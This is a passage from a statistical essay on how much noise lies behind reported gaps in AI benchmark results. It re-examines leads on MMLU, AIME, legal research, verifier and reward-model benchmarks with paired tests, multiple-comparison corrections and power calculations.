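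The paper's 16 average scores (eight models on two kinds of conversation) have a standard deviation of 14.2 points, and the typical noise is 3.3 points. These give the published intraclass correlation, 14.2²/(14.2² + 3.3²) = 0.949. It is high because the scores range from 47% to 93%. If the true scores had a standard deviation of only 3 points, the same noise would have given an intraclass correlation of about 0.45.

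A high value means that a benchmark can separate strong models from weak ones, but it doesn't make a small gap reliable. On one of the two kinds of conversation, Qwen3-32B averaged 73.3% over the 20 sets and GPT-5.1 averaged 70.2%. With all 600 conversations, this 3.1-point lead is almost four standard errors, even without pairing. But on a single set of 30, an unpaired comparison would put GPT-5.1 ahead about one time in five.

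### Deterministic answers

A model that always gives the same answers has no spread between runs, but its score still depends on which questions were sampled. Some readers overlook this and conclude that there is no noise left. In Wang's counterexample, model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and model B answers 52, both without any randomness. A score of 50% on 100 random questions has a standard deviation of 5 points, so a 2-point difference is unremarkable.

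The case against B's lead is even stronger, because 5 points is the standard deviation of one score, not of the gap between two. If the questions that A gets right are unrelated to those that B gets right, the gap has a standard deviation of about 7 points and the p-value is 0.78. In the most favorable case for B, it gets right every question that A does, plus two more, and the exact McNemar p-value is 0.5.

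With deterministic decoding, another researcher using the same model, questions and machine should get the same scores. But a different set of 100 questions would still produce different scores.

### A win on every benchmark

Leading on five benchmarks out of five is better than leading on one, but it is not significant at the 5% level. If two methods are equally good and the benchmarks are independent, each lead is a coin toss, and five tosses all land the same way with probability 2 × 0.5⁵ = 0.0625. Six leads out of six would be significant, with a p-value of 0.031.

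The benchmarks are seldom independent when the claim is about a training method, because the same trained model produces all five scores. A lucky training run raises all of them. Suppose the measured gap on each benchmark is the sum of shared luck in training and separate luck with the questions. If the two parts have equal variance, any two gaps have a correlation of 0.5. If the gaps are also normally distributed, equally good methods produce a clean sweep on *k* benchmarks with probability 2/(*k* + 1). The table gives this probability for three levels of correlation.

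| Benchmarks | Independent | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.5% | 40% | 63% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 33% | 58% |
| 7 | 1.6% | 25% | 52% |

When a claim is about two finished checkpoints, random variation between training runs does not count as noise, so the "Independent" column is a fair guide as long as the benchmarks share no questions.

Counting wins also ignores their size. Wang suggests dividing each gap by its standard error to get a *z*-score and then combining the scores:

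combined *z* = Σ*wᵢzᵢ* / √(Σ*wᵢ*²)

The weights *w* reflect how much each benchmark matters, and equal weights are the suggested starting point. The strength of the evidence from five wins out of five depends on the size of the leads. Five leads of 1.2 standard errors each combine to *z* = 2.7 (*p* = 0.007), while five leads of 0.2 standard errors combine to *z* = 0.45 (*p* = 0.65).

In the main results of *SD-Search*, the new method beats AutoRefine, one of its baselines, on all seven question-answering benchmarks. The largest lead is 5.8 points on Bamboogle, but Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so that is about 1.3 standard errors by Wang's rule of thumb. The smallest lead, 0.3 points on Natural Questions, is 0.4 standard errors. Most of the evidence comes from four larger sets, where leads of 1.7 to 3.1 points are between 3.5 and 6 standard errors. The combined *z* is about 7.6, so question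 noise is not a plausible explanation for the seven wins, though the count of wins alone could not have shown this.

### A win at every model size or with every seed

In *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe a way to choose which preference pairs to train on at each stage. They ran their two smallest tests, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, eight times each, and added that "consistency of gains across four independent model scales further mitigates single-run noise".

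This is correct about run noise, and the consistency across the four models also reduces training noise, since each was trained separately. But all four models learned from the same 4,134 preference pairs and answered the same test questions. If the 30 AIME problems happen to suit the method, they can raise its score with all four models.

Suppose the gap on AIME has 4 points of question noise, shared by every model size, and 4 points of combined run and training noise, independent for each size. The average gap over four sizes then has a standard error of √(4² + 4²/4), or 4.5 points. It would be 2.8 points if the four results were independent. Adding more model sizes can't bring the standard error below 4 points. The correlation between the gaps at any two sizes is 0.5, so one or the other of two equally good methods would win at all four sizes 40% of the time.

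Wins across training seeds have the same limitation. In *SD-Search*, the new method's average score was higher than AutoRefine's on each of five seeds. The paper describes the gaps as "consistent rather than as the result of formal significance testing", partly because it used only five seeds. The lead is convincing here because the benchmarks together have more than 50,000 questions. Question noise adds a standard error of about 0.7 points to the average of the seven benchmark scores, nearly all of it from Bamboogle, and training noise adds about 0.5. With both included, the 2.4-point lead is about 2.9 standard errors.

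On one year of AIME, a lead that repeats across training runs could mean very little. Suppose a new method reliably solves two problems that the old one misses, and the two methods do equally well on the other 28. The researchers train each method five times, and the scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. A *t*-test on the ten scores gives a p-value below 0.001 for the 6.7-point gap. But the new method is clearly better on only two problems, and a split of two to none has an exact p-value of 0.5. The researchers can say that retraining would again produce a lead on these 30 problems, but they have almost no evidence that the lead would hold on next year's.

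### A lead at every number of candidates

Sun and colleagues tested their verifiers in best-of-N with 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 candidates per question. One version of the new method beat the ordinary one-number verifier at all five values of N, with each of two base models. The leads ranged from 0.2 to 2.4 points, or from one question to 12. The authors describe their new verifiers as "consistently better than the scalar regression baseline". (A second version was less consistent. With one base model it tied at two values of N and fell behind at a third.)

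When one curve lies above another at five points on a graph, the five gaps are weaker evidence than five independent comparisons, because they all use the same two verifiers and the same 500 questions. They usually share candidates as well, because researchers tend to generate the largest pool once and take the smaller sets from it. If the first 64 candidates are part of the 128, the top-scoring candidate among the 128 is in the first 64 half of the time, and the verifier then selects the same solution at both values of N. If the five gaps had a correlation of 0.8, one or the other of two equally good verifiers would lead at all five points more than half the time, as in the table above.

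The individual leads are also weak evidence. With eight candidates, only 29.8% of the questions had a correct answer among the candidates, so two verifiers could differ in correctness on at most 149 questions. The largest lead, 12 questions with 32 candidates, would be significant in an exact test only if one verifier was right and the other wrong on no more than 30 questions. It is also the largest of ten leads, so some of it is probably luck.

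Beam search is a useful check because each verifier guides the generator to new candidates. With one base model, the new verifier tied with the ordinary one at both beam settings. With the other, the new verifier was 1.0 points behind with four beams and 0.8 points ahead with eight. The consistent lead disappeared when the candidates changed, even though the questions were the same.

A lead at every value of N shows that the lead didn't come from reporting only the most favorable value, which is a real risk when a paper reports only one.

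Training curves, which plot a model's score as training continues, can mislead in the same way, since every point comes from the same test questions. Wang calls them invalid in theory as a measure of significance, because two curves can stay apart indefinitely when the questions happen to favor one model. But they are valid in practice when run noise is much larger than question noise, because the curves then show most of the uncertainty. This was true of the two SWE-bench Verified training runs from the earlier section, where one curve lay above the other at every step.

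### Overlapping intervals

Readers often conclude that two systems do not differ because their confidence intervals overlap. Suppose two systems score 70% and 76% on separate sets of questions, each with a standard error of 2 points. Their 95% confidence intervals run from 66.1% to 73.9% and from 72.1% to 79.9%, overlapping by almost 2 points. But the standard error of the gap is √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 points, so *z* is 2.1 and the p-value is 0.03.

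The rule fails because it adds the two margins of error, as if both scores were wrong by their full margins in opposite directions. With equal standard errors, the intervals separate only when the gap reaches 3.9 standard errors of one score, while a gap of 2.8 standard errors is already significant. If both systems answered the same questions and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, a gap of 2 is significant. In the example, *z* would then be 3 and the p-value 0.003.

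*VANTAGE-Bench* includes a 3,276-item task in which a model finds the object that a phrase describes. The best open model scored 77.16 ± 0.90, and the best proprietary model scored 75.78 ± 0.87. The paper cautiously describes the lead as "comparable to its confidence interval", and the two intervals overlap slightly. Even without pairing, however, the gap is about 2.2 standard errors, and a paired test would probably give a higher figure. But these two models were selected as the best of twelve open models and the best of five proprietary ones, so a single test overstates the evidence.

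If the 95% confidence intervals of two systems do not overlap, the gap between their scores is significant at the 5% level, provided the scores are independent or positively correlated. If the intervals do overlap, the reader needs a test of the gap itself.

### Results that are not significant

Researchers also treat a non-significant result as proof that two things are equal. Sadhu and colleagues tested whether each model's accuracy differed among the 20 sets of conversations. None of the 16 tests was significant, and they write that such a result "provides direct evidence that no seed produces systematically higher or lower accuracy". By a rough calculation, each test had an 80% chance of detecting real differences only if their standard deviation was about as large as the noise, typically 3 points. The tests would usually have missed smaller differences.

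The conclusion is probably true anyway, because a seed is an arbitrary number and there is no reason to expect it to produce easier conversations. The same table also has better evidence for it. The 16 test statistics average 18.5, close to the average of about 19 expected from chance alone.

A claim of equality can be sound if the interval for the gap is narrow. *SD-Search* describes its method as "statistically indistinguishable" from Thinker, a baseline that relies on a much larger teacher model and whose five-seed average was 0.1 points higher. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about −1.2 to 1.0 points when it allows only for training noise, and from roughly −1.7 to 1.5 when it also allows for question noise. The data therefore exclude an average difference of 2 points, which is much more informative than the absence of significance.

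The two methods differ on individual benchmarks, though. Thinker leads by 4.6 points on 2Wiki, which is more than five standard errors of training noise, and SD-Search leads by about 3 points on both Natural Questions and TriviaQA. These differences cancel in the average, and an average with different weights could favor either method.

Showing that two systems are close takes more questions than many researchers expect. In the usual equivalence test, the 90% interval for the gap has to lie entirely between −δ and δ, where δ is the margin that the researcher chose in advance. If the systems are truly equal, the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of success is

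*n* = (1.645 + 1.28)² × *V*/δ² = 8.56 × *V*/δ²

where *V* is again the variance of the difference on one question. For two verifiers that disagree on 13% of questions, a margin of 2 points takes about 2,800 questions. MATH-500 could only establish that they are within 4.7 points of each other.

### A ranking that matches downstream results

Developers use reward model benchmarks to predict which reward model will work best in practice, so a benchmark is probably measuring something useful if its ranking of models agrees with their ranking in practice. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents 2,830 pairs of answers in which both answers are of good general quality but only one meets a particular user's wishes. The paper compares reward models' scores on this benchmark with their results in best-of-N and reinforcement learning. Its abstract reports a "significantly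 higher correlation with downstream performance" than earlier benchmarks.

Such comparisons often involve only a few reward models, because each one requires its own downstream experiment. The sample size for the correlation is then the number of reward models, however many answer pairs the benchmark has. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*m*(*m*² − 1))

where *m* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. With six models, there are 720 possible orders, and only 12 of them give a correlation of 0.886 or more. The two-sided p-value at that point is 2 × 12/720, or 0.033. The next lower value, 0.829, is not significant. Six models therefore need a correlation of about 0.89, which allows at most two swaps between neighbors in the ranking. Five models need perfect agreement, and with four even perfect agreement is not significant.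 Ten models need a correlation of about 0.65.

To show that one benchmark predicts better than another, researchers have to test the difference between the two correlations, which is harder still. With six models, correlations of 0.9 and 0.5 differ by only about 1.1 standard errors under the usual approximation for independent correlations. A proper test would have to account for the fact that the two correlations share the same models and downstream results. But six models leave a lot of uncertainty in any case, since a measured correlation of 0.9 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.99.

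Even a very high correlation cannot confirm a small lead. If a benchmark puts the best two of six reward models in the wrong order and ranks the others correctly, its rank correlation is still 0.94, because the correlation depends mainly on the large differences. On the 767 arts and entertainment pairs in the benchmark by Ma and colleagues, the 17 reward models used without extra training scored from 48.5% to 72.4%. Six of them scored between 60.2% and 63.2%, with a standard error of about 1.8 points each. A good correlation would support choosing a model from the top of the full range over one from the bottom, but the order of those six could easily be due to chance.

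### If only these questions matter

A more serious objection is that most of these calculations wrongly treat the test questions as a random sample. The test set is fixed, and its makers usually did not choose the questions at random. Everyone who cites MATH-500, for example, means the same 500 problems. On this view, if one verifier gets more of them right, it is better on those problems, and an error bar that accounts for other possible questions is irrelevant.

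This is correct for some purposes. The formula for subsets gives the same answer, because √(1 − *n*/*N*) is zero when the test contains every question that matters. The driving test with published questions was one example. Another is a company that wants to know which of two systems better handles a fixed list of recurring requests. If the list is complete and both systems are finished and deterministic, a lead of one request is real.

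Fixing the questions does not remove the other kinds of noise. In the earlier example of two models that score about 85% on MATH-500, run noise alone gives the gap a standard error of 1.4 points when each model answers each question once. A lead must therefore reach 2.8 points to be significant, even for these exact problems. Ten answers per question lower that threshold to 0.9 points. A claim about a training method must also account for training noise.

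Most authors want to conclude more than the fixed-set argument allows. They present a verifier as better at judging mathematics, and it would be of no use if it worked only on 500 problems whose answers are already public. An author can check how far a claim extends by asking whether losing the lead on next year's AIME would count against the method. If it would, the claim also covers new problems.

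The paired tests, McNemar's test and the sign-flip test, are valid even though the questions are not a random sample, provided a researcher interprets them as Wang does. A mixed system could toss a coin on each question and submit either A's answer or B's. In the earlier example, where A scores 85 and B scores 80, this system would match or beat A's 85 about 13% of the time. Random choices between the two sets of answers would therefore often produce a lead as large as A's on the same 100 questions.

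Very hard problems are a partial exception. Wang notes that if a system solved an important open problem, nobody would object that the sample size was one, because guessing could not explain the result. Some researchers extend this reasoning to tests of AI agents with fewer than 100 difficult tasks. It can justify concluding that a system can solve such tasks at all. But once two systems both solve some of them, showing that one solves more requires as many discordant tasks as any other comparison.

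## How many published rankings survive

Researchers have re-tested several published rankings with methods like those described above. The share of gaps that held up ranged from almost none to most, largely because the researchers counted different things.

### Rankings on large knowledge tests

Chandrahas tested the differences between nine chat models' MMLU scores, taken from the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test with 14,042 questions, and the scores ran from 69.4% for Llama 3 8B to 89.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The results for individual questions are not public, so Chandrahas constructed a list of right and wrong answers for each model that matched its score. In an unpaired permutation test on all 36 pairs, with Holm's correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking (1.3, 1.0 and 0.8 points) were not significant.

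All three non-significant gaps came close to significance, with adjusted p-values of 0.065. By the normal approximation, their uncorrected p-values are about 0.017, 0.025 and 0.029, so each gap would be significant if tested alone. They would probably have been significant in a paired test, even after correction. By Wang's rule of thumb, pairing halves the variance, which would raise the gaps from about 2.2–2.4 standard errors to 3.1–3.4. Chandrahas accordingly calls three an upper bound on the number of non-significant gaps.

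The source table also does not make clear whether Meta ran every competing model itself or copied some scores from their developers, and no statistical test can fix that. The standard error of each gap is about half a point, so a different prompt could change a gap by more than the choice of questions does.

Kotawala had the results for each question and could use paired tests. The first analysis covered the 40 comparisons mentioned earlier, among five open models on four tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. Kotawala classed 11 of the 40 as unresolved.

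| Gap, in points | Comparisons | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 to 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 to 5 | 10 | 4 |
| 5 to 15 | 17 | 0 |
| Over 15 | 6 | 0 |

A gap counts as resolved only if it is at least 2.80 standard errors, the size of true gap that a test would detect 80% of the time. This is equivalent to requiring a p-value below about 0.005, so an unresolved gap can still be significant at the 5% level. At least seven of the 11 unresolved comparisons, including the borderline HellaSwag pair from an earlier section, would also fail an ordinary test at the 5% level or fall very close to its threshold.

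The second analysis covered the nine neighboring pairs among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, with 12,032 questions. Four pairs were unresolved, with gaps of 0.08, 0.10, 0.22 and 0.86 points. The 0.86-point gap is about 2.7 standard errors by Kotawala's figures, with a p-value of 0.007. It would pass an ordinary significance test, even with Holm's correction for nine comparisons, so the usual standard would leave three pairs unresolved rather than four.

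Kotawala then treated the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro as clusters, and the number of unresolved pairs rose to six. The most striking change was in the 6.6-point gap between fourth and fifth place. Resolving it would take 13,621 questions with clustering, compared with 432 without, because the lead came mainly from a few subjects.

Clustering by subject is unnecessary if the ranking is only about these 14 subjects, because they are then not a sample. It matters if the ranking is about academic knowledge in general, because a lead that comes from a few subjects might not carry over to others. The count also depends on how the clusters are drawn. It was five when each subject was split in half, and all nine when questions were grouped by how many of the ten models answered them correctly. The last grouping is hard to interpret because nobody samples questions by difficulty group. Kotawala presents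 the clustering as a sensitivity analysis and does not claim that six is the true number.

### Thirteen models on 413 legal questions

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 413 legal research questions written by practicing attorneys. The models could search the web and case law. An answer counted as correct only if it met every criterion in the question's grading guide and its citations checked out. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, got 42.9% right, and the weakest got 12.6%.

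They also published a McNemar test for each of the 12 neighboring pairs, with the discordant counts, which very few papers do. Only two pairs differed significantly:

| Pair | Scores | Only the higher-ranked model right | Only the lower-ranked model right | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | 38.5 and 31.2 | 57 | 27 | 0.001 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 | 20.8 and 15.5 | 43 | 21 | 0.006 |

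The paper mentions no correction for multiple comparisons. Holm's method for 12 tests would require the second-smallest p-value to be below 0.0045, which it is not, so only the pair with the smallest p-value would remain significant.

This result was predictable from the size of the test. The 13 scores span about 30 points, so adjacent scores are 2.5 points apart on average. The top two models disagree on 22% of the questions, and at that rate a test with 413 questions can reliably detect only gaps of about 6.5 points or more. Detecting a gap of 2.5 points would take about 2,750 questions. Each question took around four hours of attorneys' time to produce, so a test of that size would need about 11,000 hours.

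The ranking as a whole is still informative. About 60 of the 78 pairs of models differ by more than 4.5 points, roughly the smallest gap that would be significant in a single paired test. About 50 pairs would still differ significantly after a Bonferroni correction for all 78 comparisons. Drozdov and colleagues conclude that the leaderboard supports "tiers rather than a strict ordering". A reader can be confident that Claude Opus 4.8 did better than GLM-5.2, which came fourth, but not that it did better than GPT-5.5, which came second.

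### Rankings that change when a test is repeated

Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Do Repetitions Matter?*, tested eight models on 105 mathematics problems. They gave the problems in English and Spanish, with and without an instruction to reason step by step, and ran each of the four conditions three times at a temperature of 0.7. In 10 of the 12 resulting single-run rankings, at least one pair of models was in a different order than in the ranking based on all three runs.

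This result is less serious than it sounds, because eight models form 28 pairs and a single reversal is enough for a ranking to count as changed. If two models are nearly tied, their order will often flip by chance even when the other 27 pairs are stable. The three-run ranking used as the reference also has its own noise, and it includes the single run being compared with it, which makes the two rankings look more alike than rankings from two independent tests would.

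Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues found that the same models differed significantly from Grok-4, the leader, whether they used one run or three. This is consistent with the reversals, which mostly affect closely ranked models, because most of the significant differences were very large. For o3-mini, which came second, the odds of a right answer were 0.79 times those of Grok-4, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 1.17. The two models could be equally good, so their order in a single run is weak evidence of which is better.

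They recommend at least two runs, since a second run removed about 83% of the reversals. They also report that going from one run to three reduced the standard error of a score by only 5%, from 2.88 to 2.73 points. This is inconsistent with their statement that the error fell roughly with the square root of the number of runs, which would mean a 42% reduction. The recommendation to repeat the test is sound either way, but the paper is a poor source for how much precision repetition adds.

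### A claimed decline on new versions of old questions

The same kind of check is useful for comparing one model's scores on two tests. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues built the benchmark GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 grade-school problems from an older test, GSM8K, into templates and filling in new names and numbers to make 50 new versions of each. Most of the 25 models they tested scored lower on the new versions than on the originals. The researchers suggested that the models might have seen the originals in training, and argued more broadly that language models do not reason formally.

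Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) compared each model's two scores with Fisher's exact test, an unpaired test for proportions. Three models did significantly worse on the new versions, one did significantly better, and the other 21 showed no significant difference. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 25 tests.

These 21 results are not evidence that the models did equally well on the original problems and the new versions. Each model answered only 100 original problems, so a score of 85% on them has a standard error of 3.6 points. The true decline would have to be about 10 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Phi-3.5-mini, for example, scored 88.0% on the originals and 82.1% on the new versions, and this 5.9-point drop was not significant. A paired test by template would have been more sensitive, because both scores come from the same 100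 problems, but the results for each problem were not public.

Ivanova and colleagues also tested for a decline across models. Because several of the 25 models were versions of the same model, they used two sets of seven less closely related ones. The decline was significant at the 5% level in the set with the largest models, and the evidence was weaker in the set with the smallest. Neither result could have reached the 1% level, because a two-sided test of this kind on seven models cannot give a p-value below 0.016.

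Even a clear decline could have had more than one cause. The new numbers are larger than the original ones in the one template that the benchmark's paper prints in full. One quantity is 62 in the original problem but between 100 and 500 in the new versions. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often Phi-3.5-mini makes mistakes in addition and estimated that it would get all the arithmetic right 82.1% of the time with the new numbers, and 86.6% with a range that included the original ones. That 4.5-point difference is more than half the size of the model's overall drop, although one template cannot represent all 100.

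The claim that models do worse when an irrelevant sentence is added to each benchmark problem also held up. The drop was statistically significant for every model, and the drops were large enough to detect with a test of 100 problems.

### Why the counts do not add up to one figure

The re-analyses differ in almost every respect:

| Re-analysis | Questions | What it counts | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
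| Chandrahas | 14,042 | 8 neighboring pairs | Unpaired test, Holm over 36 pairs | 3 not significant |
| Kotawala, Open LLM Leaderboard | Four tasks | All 40 pairs | Paired, at least 2.80 standard errors | 11 unresolved |
| Kotawala, MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 9 neighboring pairs | Paired, at least 2.80 standard errors | 4 unresolved, 6 with clustering |
| Drozdov and colleagues | 413 | 12 neighboring pairs | McNemar's test, no correction | 10 not significant |
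| Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues | 105 | 12 single-run rankings | Any pair in a different order | 10 changed |
| Ivanova and colleagues | 100 originals, 5,000 new versions | 25 models, each with itself | Fisher's exact test, no correction | 21 not significant |

The combined failure rate of 59% (17 of 29 neighboring pairs) for the first, third and fourth rows has no useful meaning because it depends heavily on how many models each benchmark compared. Ten of the 17 failures come from the legal benchmark, which had only 413 questions and 13 closely spaced models. With five models spread over the same range, its neighbors would have been about 7.5 points apart, and most of the gaps would have been significant.

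Comparing all pairs of models instead of only neighboring pairs changes the result even more. On the legal benchmark, 17% of neighboring pairs differed significantly, compared with roughly three quarters of all pairs. The share of neighboring pairs describes how reliable the exact order is, while the share of all pairs describes how often a reader who picks two models at random can tell which is better.

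The criteria also affect the results in different ways. An unpaired test misses some gaps that a paired one would detect, and a threshold of 2.80 standard errors rejects some gaps that are significant by the usual standard. Any two models with close scores can change order, whether or not anyone claimed that they differed. The re-analysts also chose their cases, and probably chose some because the original claims looked doubtful.

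The counts are more useful when each gap is compared with the smallest gap its test could detect. An unpaired test on MMLU's 14,042 questions can detect a gap of about 1.2 points when scores are near 85%, and the three gaps that failed were 1.3 points or less. A test on the legal benchmark could detect a gap of about 6.5 points, and ten of the 12 gaps between neighbors in its ranking were below 3. In both cases, this comparison would have predicted most of the outcomes.

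### Reinforcement learning methods on AIME'24

The best-known re-evaluation of reasoning methods is by Hochlehnert and colleagues. Besides measuring run noise, they retested published models under uniform conditions, with ten runs each on AIME'24, AIME'25 and AMC'23. Nine of these models were trained further from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B (here called the base model) with reinforcement learning.

Many of the new scores were well below the published ones. For example, the developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but in the new results the three models scored only 0.2 to 2.6 points above the base model on AIME'24. In a chart in the paper, the gains of several methods fall inside the range of the base model's single-run scores, and the caption states that the methods "do not significantly outperform the base model".

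That comparison uses the wrong yardstick. The base model's single runs have a standard deviation of 4.8 points, but the chart compares them with averages of ten runs, which vary much less. One of the methods, STILL-3, scored 34.7% with a standard deviation of 5.5, while the base model scored 28.7%. The standard error of the gap is

√((5.5² + 4.8²)/10) = 2.3 points

so *t* is 6.0/2.3, or about 2.6, and the p-value is 0.018. The average for STILL-3 is well inside the range of the base model's single runs, but it is still significantly higher on these 30 problems.

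The next table gives the same calculation for all nine methods. Each entry is the gain over the base model in points, with the number of standard errors in brackets. The last column combines the three tests, which have 100 problems in total.

| Method | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | AMC'23 | All 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 8.3 (3.2) | 8.0 (3.7) | 4.7 (2.5) | 6.8 (5.4) |
| FastCuRL | 7.6 (3.7) | 4.7 (2.3) | 7.3 (4.1) | 6.6 (5.9) |
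| STILL-3 | 6.0 (2.6) | 1.7 (0.7) | 1.0 (0.5) | 2.7 (2.0) |
| II-Thought | 3.3 (1.4) | 1.7 (0.8) | 8.0 (3.9) | 4.7 (3.7) |
| Open-RS2 | 2.6 (0.9) | 0.4 (0.2) | 1.5 (0.7) | 1.5 (1.1) |
| Open-RS3 | 1.0 (0.5) | 2.4 (0.9) | −2.3 (−1.1) | 0.1 (0.1) |
| Open-RS1 | 0.2 (0.1) | −1.0 (−0.5) | 3.5 (2.2) | 1.2 (1.0) |
| L1-Max | −1.0 (−0.5) | −1.3 (−0.6) | 1.7 (0.8) | 0.0 (0.0) |
| L1-Exact | −4.3 (−2.3) | 0.0 (0.0) | −1.0 (−0.6) | −1.7 (−1.6) |

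On AIME'24, FastCuRL and DeepScaleR remain significantly better than the base model after Holm's correction for nine comparisons, but STILL-3 does not. Its gains on the other two tests are also small. On all 100 problems, FastCuRL, DeepScaleR and II-Thought are clearly ahead of the base model as far as run noise is concerned. (The developers of the two L1 models wanted shorter answers rather than higher accuracy, so their lack of gains is not a failure.)

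Question noise weakens these results. Its size can't be calculated without the results for each problem, but Wang's measurements on MATH-500 give a rough guide. If question noise in the gap is half the run noise from a single run, which is somewhat more than Wang typically found, the gains on all 100 problems fall to 3.2 standard errors for FastCuRL, 2.9 for DeepScaleR, 2.0 for II-Thought and 1.1 for STILL-3. FastCuRL and DeepScaleR would still pass Holm's correction. Hochlehnert and colleagues released all their model outputs, so another researcher could measure question noise instead of assuming its size.

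They are more careful in the text of their paper than in the caption. They describe the gains of DeepScaleR as robust and significant and those of FastCuRL and II-Thought as modest, although they do not name a significance test. The table supports their verdict on the Open-RS models and STILL-3, but it does not support treating FastCuRL much differently from DeepScaleR, since they score within a point of each other on AIME'24 and almost equally over the 100 problems.

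They also interpret smaller gains on AIME'25 as a sign that the methods were overfitted to older problems, but the evidence for this is weak for the models in the table. FastCuRL gained 7.6 points on AIME'24 and 4.7 on AIME'25, but the 2.9-point difference is only one standard error. For STILL-3, the difference is 4.3 points, or 1.2 standard errors. A method's true gain may be the same on both tests even if the measured gain is significant on only one.

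The evidence is stronger for methods that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. One of them, LIMR, gained 10.0 points on AIME'24 and lost 0.9 on AIME'25, a difference of almost five standard errors. Another, Oat-Zero, gained 7.3 points on AIME'24 and 0.1 on AIME'25, a difference of 3.4 standard errors. These standard errors still leave out question noise. AIME'25 was also harder for the starting model, which scored 8.7% on it and 20.7% on AIME'24.

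Each entry in the table comes from one trained model, so these results apply to the published checkpoints, not to the training methods.

### A close look at one verifier benchmark

No comparable re-evaluation of reward models or verifiers was available, but some published tables contain enough detail for a rough check. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) built a test called Principia VerifyBench to compare verifiers that judge whether a model's formula or matrix is equivalent to the reference answer.

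They sampled 200 cases in which two verifiers disagreed about an answer. The verifiers were o3, a language model from OpenAI, and math-verify, a program that compares formulas by fixed rules. They had two people label each case and kept the 168 on which the two people agreed. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of cases.

| Verifier | Agreement with people | Cases right, of 168 |
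|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.24% | 160 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.64% | 159 |
| o3 | 94.05% | 158 |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.45% | 157 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.26% | 155 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 91.66% | 154 |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 88.69% | 149 |
| general-verifier (1.5B) | 82.74% | 139 |
| CompassVerifier-3B | 81.55% | 137 |
| math-verify | 5.95% | 10 |

The top two verifiers differ by one case. The leader's Wilson interval runs from 90.9% to 97.6%, which includes the scores of the next five verifiers. The leader is fewer than six cases ahead of each of the next four, so no exact paired test could find a significant difference between it and any of them. It could be significantly better than CompassVerifier-32B only if it got six cases right that CompassVerifier-32B missed and missed none that CompassVerifier-32B got right.

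The counts also show a small inconsistency. Qwen3-14B's published precision and recall imply 158 right answers rather than 157, and that one extra answer would change the ranking by tying it with o3.

Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose language model makes a better verifier than one fine-tuned for the task. They write that the fine-tuned verifiers scored below 90%, but the largest of these scored 91.66%, one case behind Qwen3-4B. The data show that the best general models beat the smallest fine-tuned ones, but cannot show that general models are better at every size.

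When scores are high, readers can sometimes tell whether a difference is significant without the results for each case, because two verifiers can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. GPT-OSS-120B made eight errors and CompassVerifier-7B made 19, so they disagree on at most 27 cases. If none of their errors overlap, the split is 19 to 8 and the exact p-value is 0.052. Any overlap makes the p-value smaller, so the difference is very probably significant. The difference between GPT-OSS-120B and general-verifier, which made 29 errors, is significant however their errors overlap.

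The test includes only cases on which o3 and math-verify disagreed. Exactly one of the two is right in each case, so their scores must add up to 100%. Math-verify's score of 5.95% therefore does not mean that it is wrong on 94% of ordinary answers.

A training experiment in the same paper illustrates this. Aggarwal and colleagues trained the same small model with three different verifiers supplying the reward. When it trained on their own problems, which have complex answers, its average score over eight tests rose from 13.3% to 31.8% with GPT-OSS-120B and to 16.3% with math-verify, but fell to 9.5% with general-verifier. So the verifier with 10 right answers out of 168 produced a better model than the one with 139. Each result comes from a single training run, but the 15-point gap between the top two is unlikely to be noise.

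### Thirteen leads from six papers

The next table uses the same check to sort 13 leads from six 2025 and 2026 papers. Each paper compares reward models or verifiers and reports both a lead and the size of the test set. Four appeared in earlier sections, and the other two are the ThinkPRM paper and one by Aggarwal and colleagues. For each test, the table uses the gap between the top two systems if the paper gives a full table of scores. Otherwise, it uses the lead over the closest rival for which the paper gives a number. If a paper reports several settings, the table uses the largest gap.

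A lead is "too small" if it is under six questions, because no exact paired test could find it significant. It is "clear" if it is significant even without pairing. The remaining leads are "open", because their significance depends on how often the two systems disagree, which the papers do not report.

| Paper and test | Lead, in points | Size | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khalifa, beam search on MATH-500 problems | About 5 | 5 of 100 questions | Too small |
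| Khalifa, GPQA physics | 8 | 7 of 86 questions | Open |
| Khalifa, LiveCodeBench | 4.5 | 9 of 200 questions | Open |
| Khalifa, part of OmniMath | 7.2 (F1) | 200 solutions | Open |
| Khalifa, two hardest parts of ProcessBench | Up to 8 (F1) | 2,000 solutions | Clear |
| Aggarwal, Principia VerifyBench | 0.6 | 1 of 168 cases | Too small |
| Aggarwal, reward for training on simpler answers | 1.6 | 2,158 problems | Open |
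| Aggarwal, reward for training on complex answers | 14.8 | 2,158 problems | Clear |
| Malik, RewardBench 2 | 2.0 | 1,865 prompts | Open |
| Sun, best-of-N on MATH-500 | At most 2.4 | 12 of 500 questions | Open |
| Sun, beam search on MATH-500 | At most 1.0 | 5 of 500 questions | Too small |
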